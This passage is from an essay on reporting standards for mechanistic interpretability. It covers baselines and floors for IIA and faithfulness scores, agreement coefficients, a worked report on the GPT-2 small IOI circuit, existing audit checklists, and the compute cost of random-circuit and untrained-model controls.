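An explanation tested by IIA should score above all three floors, so the highest floor is the one to use. If the variable is the final answer itself, copying the whole state is the right behavior, and its score counts as a ceiling instead of a floor. The model's accuracy is the ceiling because a correct algorithm doesn't predict the model's mistakes. That ceiling becomes 100% if researchers keep only pairs the model answers correctly. The floors replace kappa, which assumes independent answers, an assumption that fails here. An untrained model shows how much of the score the search can produce by itself. If the floor is close to the ceiling, even a perfect IIA is weak evidence.

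IIA also depends on how much each test swaps. Asiaee reduced an image classifier from 512 hidden units to 256. The reduced network agreed with the original on 99% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and on 69% when the chance was 50%. Papers should report the swapping rule next to the score.

### Rules for kappa

Researchers should always print the two-by-two table of counts, because readers can calculate every coefficient from it. If the task has more than two answers, they should also separate matching wrong answers from differing ones, as Zhang and colleagues advise.

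Neither kappa nor AC1 should appear alone, since the published IOI circuit gets 0.17 on one and 0.99 on the other.

When one answer dominates, papers should report agreement within each stratum first and any coefficient second. A workable threshold for dominance is 90%, the highest accuracy Klein and colleagues advise for tests of error consistency. If two sources each give the dominant answer 90% of the time, chance agreement is 82%.

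If the rare stratum holds only a few cases, researchers should report the counts without a coefficient. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks with five and seven model errors but kept a subtraction task with 56. A minimum of 30 cases is a reasonable compromise, although any cut-off is a judgment call. With 30 errors, a reproduction rate of 50% is uncertain by about 18 percentage points in either direction. The subtraction task meets this minimum in the main comparison, but not when Zhang and colleagues match errors with correct answers of similar margin, because only 20 of the 56 errors have a match.

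### A model report for the IOI circuit

The table shows the procedure applied to the 26-head circuit. "Original" refers to the study by Wang and colleagues, and "later" to the one by Zhang and colleagues. The four counts, kappa and informedness follow from the later study's agreement rates. A blank cell means the studies give no figure.

| Item | Figure |
|---|---|
| Claim | The circuit reproduces GPT-2 small's choice between two names, including its errors |
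| Circuit | 26 attention heads at fixed text positions, with all MLPs active |
| Later test set | 100,000 prompts from 15 templates, in both name orders |
| Later mean ablation | Averages by template and position over 128 prompts with three different names |
| Original logit differences: circuit, floor, intact model | 3.10, 0, 3.56 |
| Original normalized score | 0.87 |
| Later logit differences: circuit, empty circuit, intact model | |
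| Later normalized score: mean, resample, optimal ablation | 0.956, 0.644, 0.906 |
| Interval for any normalized score | |
| Both right, only circuit wrong, only model wrong, both wrong (mean ablation) | 98,620, 496, 750, 134 |
| Agreement where the model is right | 99.5% |
| Agreement where the model is wrong | 15.2% |
| Difference between the two, with 95% interval | 84.3 points (82.0 to 86.6) |
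| Kappa and informedness | 0.17 and 0.15 |
| Logit difference of random sets of 26 heads | |
| Constant-bias control, on 26,000 other prompts | 20.4% of errors reproduced, compared with 14.2% without the bias |
| Effect of removing the circuit on other tasks | |

The later study's logit differences are left blank, which makes the two studies' scores under mean ablation, 0.87 and 0.956, hard to reconcile. If neither the circuit's nor the model's logit difference changed between the studies, a score of 0.956 would require a floor of about −6.9. Such a floor would mean a very strong preference for the wrong name, and averaging over prompts with three different names should not produce one. At least one of the two logit differences therefore probably changed, but readers can't tell by how much.

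Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* also audits this circuit. It reports that the original study used a random baseline of equal size but doesn't give the value, so that cell stays blank. It lists as missing a confidence interval, tests on other tasks, and a full analysis under resample ablation, which the later study partly supplies.

When Wang and colleagues ablated the heads outside the circuit, 87% of the logit difference remained. The same audit misreports this figure as the drop in logit difference when researchers ablate the circuit itself. Reporting the raw logit differences with the percentage (3.10 for the circuit and 3.56 for the full model) makes this kind of mistake easier to avoid.

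### Existing checklists and toolkits

CircuitKIT (July 2026) already automates much of the procedure. Its six main checks cover patching, ablation, stability across prompt samples, robustness to prompt changes, baselines, and transfer to a related task. It takes the floor from the corrupted prompt and clamps scores only if the user asks. It can also grade a dataset on criteria such as whether the model's logit difference is large enough, which lets users find a narrow range before they run a search.

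Its baselines are random circuits and circuits made of the components with the largest weights, both the same size as the proposed circuit. It also reports the circuit's raw value divided by the baseline's, but this ratio is unstable when the baseline is close to zero. For example, if the IOI circuit's value is 3.10 and random circuits average 0.1, the ratio is 31. If they average 0.2, the ratio falls to 15.5, although the normalized score with the random average as its floor stays at about 0.86 or 0.87. The normalized score is therefore the better summary. None of the six checks measures how often the circuit reproduces the model's errors.

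Mechanistic Validity's *How to Report a Baseline* requires three baselines for any IIA or faithfulness score:

- 100 random directions in the model's activation space, with their mean, standard deviation and 95th percentile
- three untrained copies of the model
- the best published result for the same task and model

An untrained model is the baseline the table recommends for IIA. It is less useful for logit differences, because an untrained model has almost no preference between the names, which leaves no range to normalize. The best published result is useful context but can't serve as a floor, and it is comparable only if both studies used the same ablation.

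The random directions are a weaker test than they appear. In GPT-2 small, whose states have 768 dimensions, a random direction carries on average 1/768 of the squared distance between two states. If the direction stays fixed during the test, swapping the component along it changes almost nothing, so this baseline will usually be close to the no-change floor, which can be calculated without extra runs. The baseline also doesn't show how well a search for a direction could score by chance.

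In the page's example, a circuit has an IIA of 0.48, random vectors have 0.44, and the difference is dismissed as noise, but whether it is noise depends on the number of tests. The difference is about 1.8 standard errors with 1,000 independent pairs for each score, and about 5.7 with 10,000. A better objection is that the difference is small, only 7% of the distance from 0.44 to 1. The project's status table still lists both the random and the untrained baseline for this 0.48 as not computed.

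Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, give a ten-step audit for activation patching. An auditor checks that the corrupted prompts cause a measurable change, that the metric fits the hypothesis, and that the result holds with other metrics, prompts and random seeds. In their invented medical example, a model flags possible heart attacks, and researchers judge its components by the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors switch to logit differences, several components that had looked important have little or negative effect. Lan and colleagues also recommend null baselines, but they don't specify a floor for each type of score.

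Asiaee's checklist is shorter and covers what the procedure needs for its intervals. Under it, researchers state the distributions of prompts and interventions and the score they average, report a confidence sequence, describe any adaptive sampling, and either correct for testing many components or say that they haven't. Sheng and Fu's list covers overlap, including the random baseline and the tie-breaking rule.

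No list of baselines tests every assumption behind a causal claim. *Position* (2026) argues that papers making such claims should disclose their assumptions, because the usual validation metrics don't test them. For example, the search can reach a high IIA by learning a spurious alignment. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns about selective examples and recommends comparisons with behavioral methods and individual neurons. These comparisons would fit under the sixth step of the procedure.

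### Would more baselines make it easier to pick a flattering one?

A researcher who wants to impress readers can choose from six baselines and report only the one that gives the highest score. The IOI circuit, for example, scores 0.64, 0.91 or 0.96 depending on the ablation.

Listing fewer baselines wouldn't prevent selective reporting, because researchers could still try several and mention only one. Reporting the raw values makes the choice of floor matter much less, since anyone can recalculate the score with a different floor. The choice of ablation is harder to check. Readers can't use those values to calculate the score for a different ablation, and only a dated record can show that researchers chose the ablation before seeing the results.

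Picking the best of many circuits requires a separate, standard correction. The simplest one Asiaee recommends divides the permitted error probability among the candidates. For a confidence interval with a half-width of 0.05 and a sample size fixed in advance, going from one candidate to 20 raises the number of prompts required from 738 to 1,337. This correction doesn't cover a choice between floors, because scores with different floors measure different things.

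Lan and colleagues raise the related worry that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigor. They want guidelines to be one input in judging a study. A paper could follow every step above and still study an uninteresting task or misinterpret what the model's components do.

### The cost in compute

Several of the recommendations require almost no extra work. Researchers who have saved each prompt's answers already have the raw values and the two-by-two table, and they can count token frequencies without a model. If they keep only pairs the model answers correctly, they can compute the no-change floor for IIA directly from the proposed algorithm.

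Random circuits take more compute, and the proportional increase depends on the search method. ACDC runs the model about once per candidate edge, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so testing 29 random circuits on the same prompts would add about 0.1% to the compute used by the search. EAP-IG uses only a few runs per prompt, so testing the same 29 circuits could take several times as much compute as the search.

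Researchers can reduce this computation by using fewer prompts. Confirming that Asiaee's 13-head circuit had an average recovery of at least 0.95 took 357 prompts. Running 29 random circuits on 357 prompts each takes about 10,400 runs, slightly fewer than the 10,884 prompts on which Zhang and colleagues ran each IOI circuit.

The objection is strongest for null controls that require training. Repeating an alignment search on three untrained networks roughly quadruples the compute required, and a frozen-encoder control means training a second autoencoder. Few groups have enough compute to do this for the largest models. Running the control on a smaller model is a poor substitute, because Heap and colleagues found that trained networks had a clearer advantage over random ones in small models than in the largest model they tested. A group that can't run the control can still publish its raw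 results, but it should not claim that the score reflects what the model has learned.
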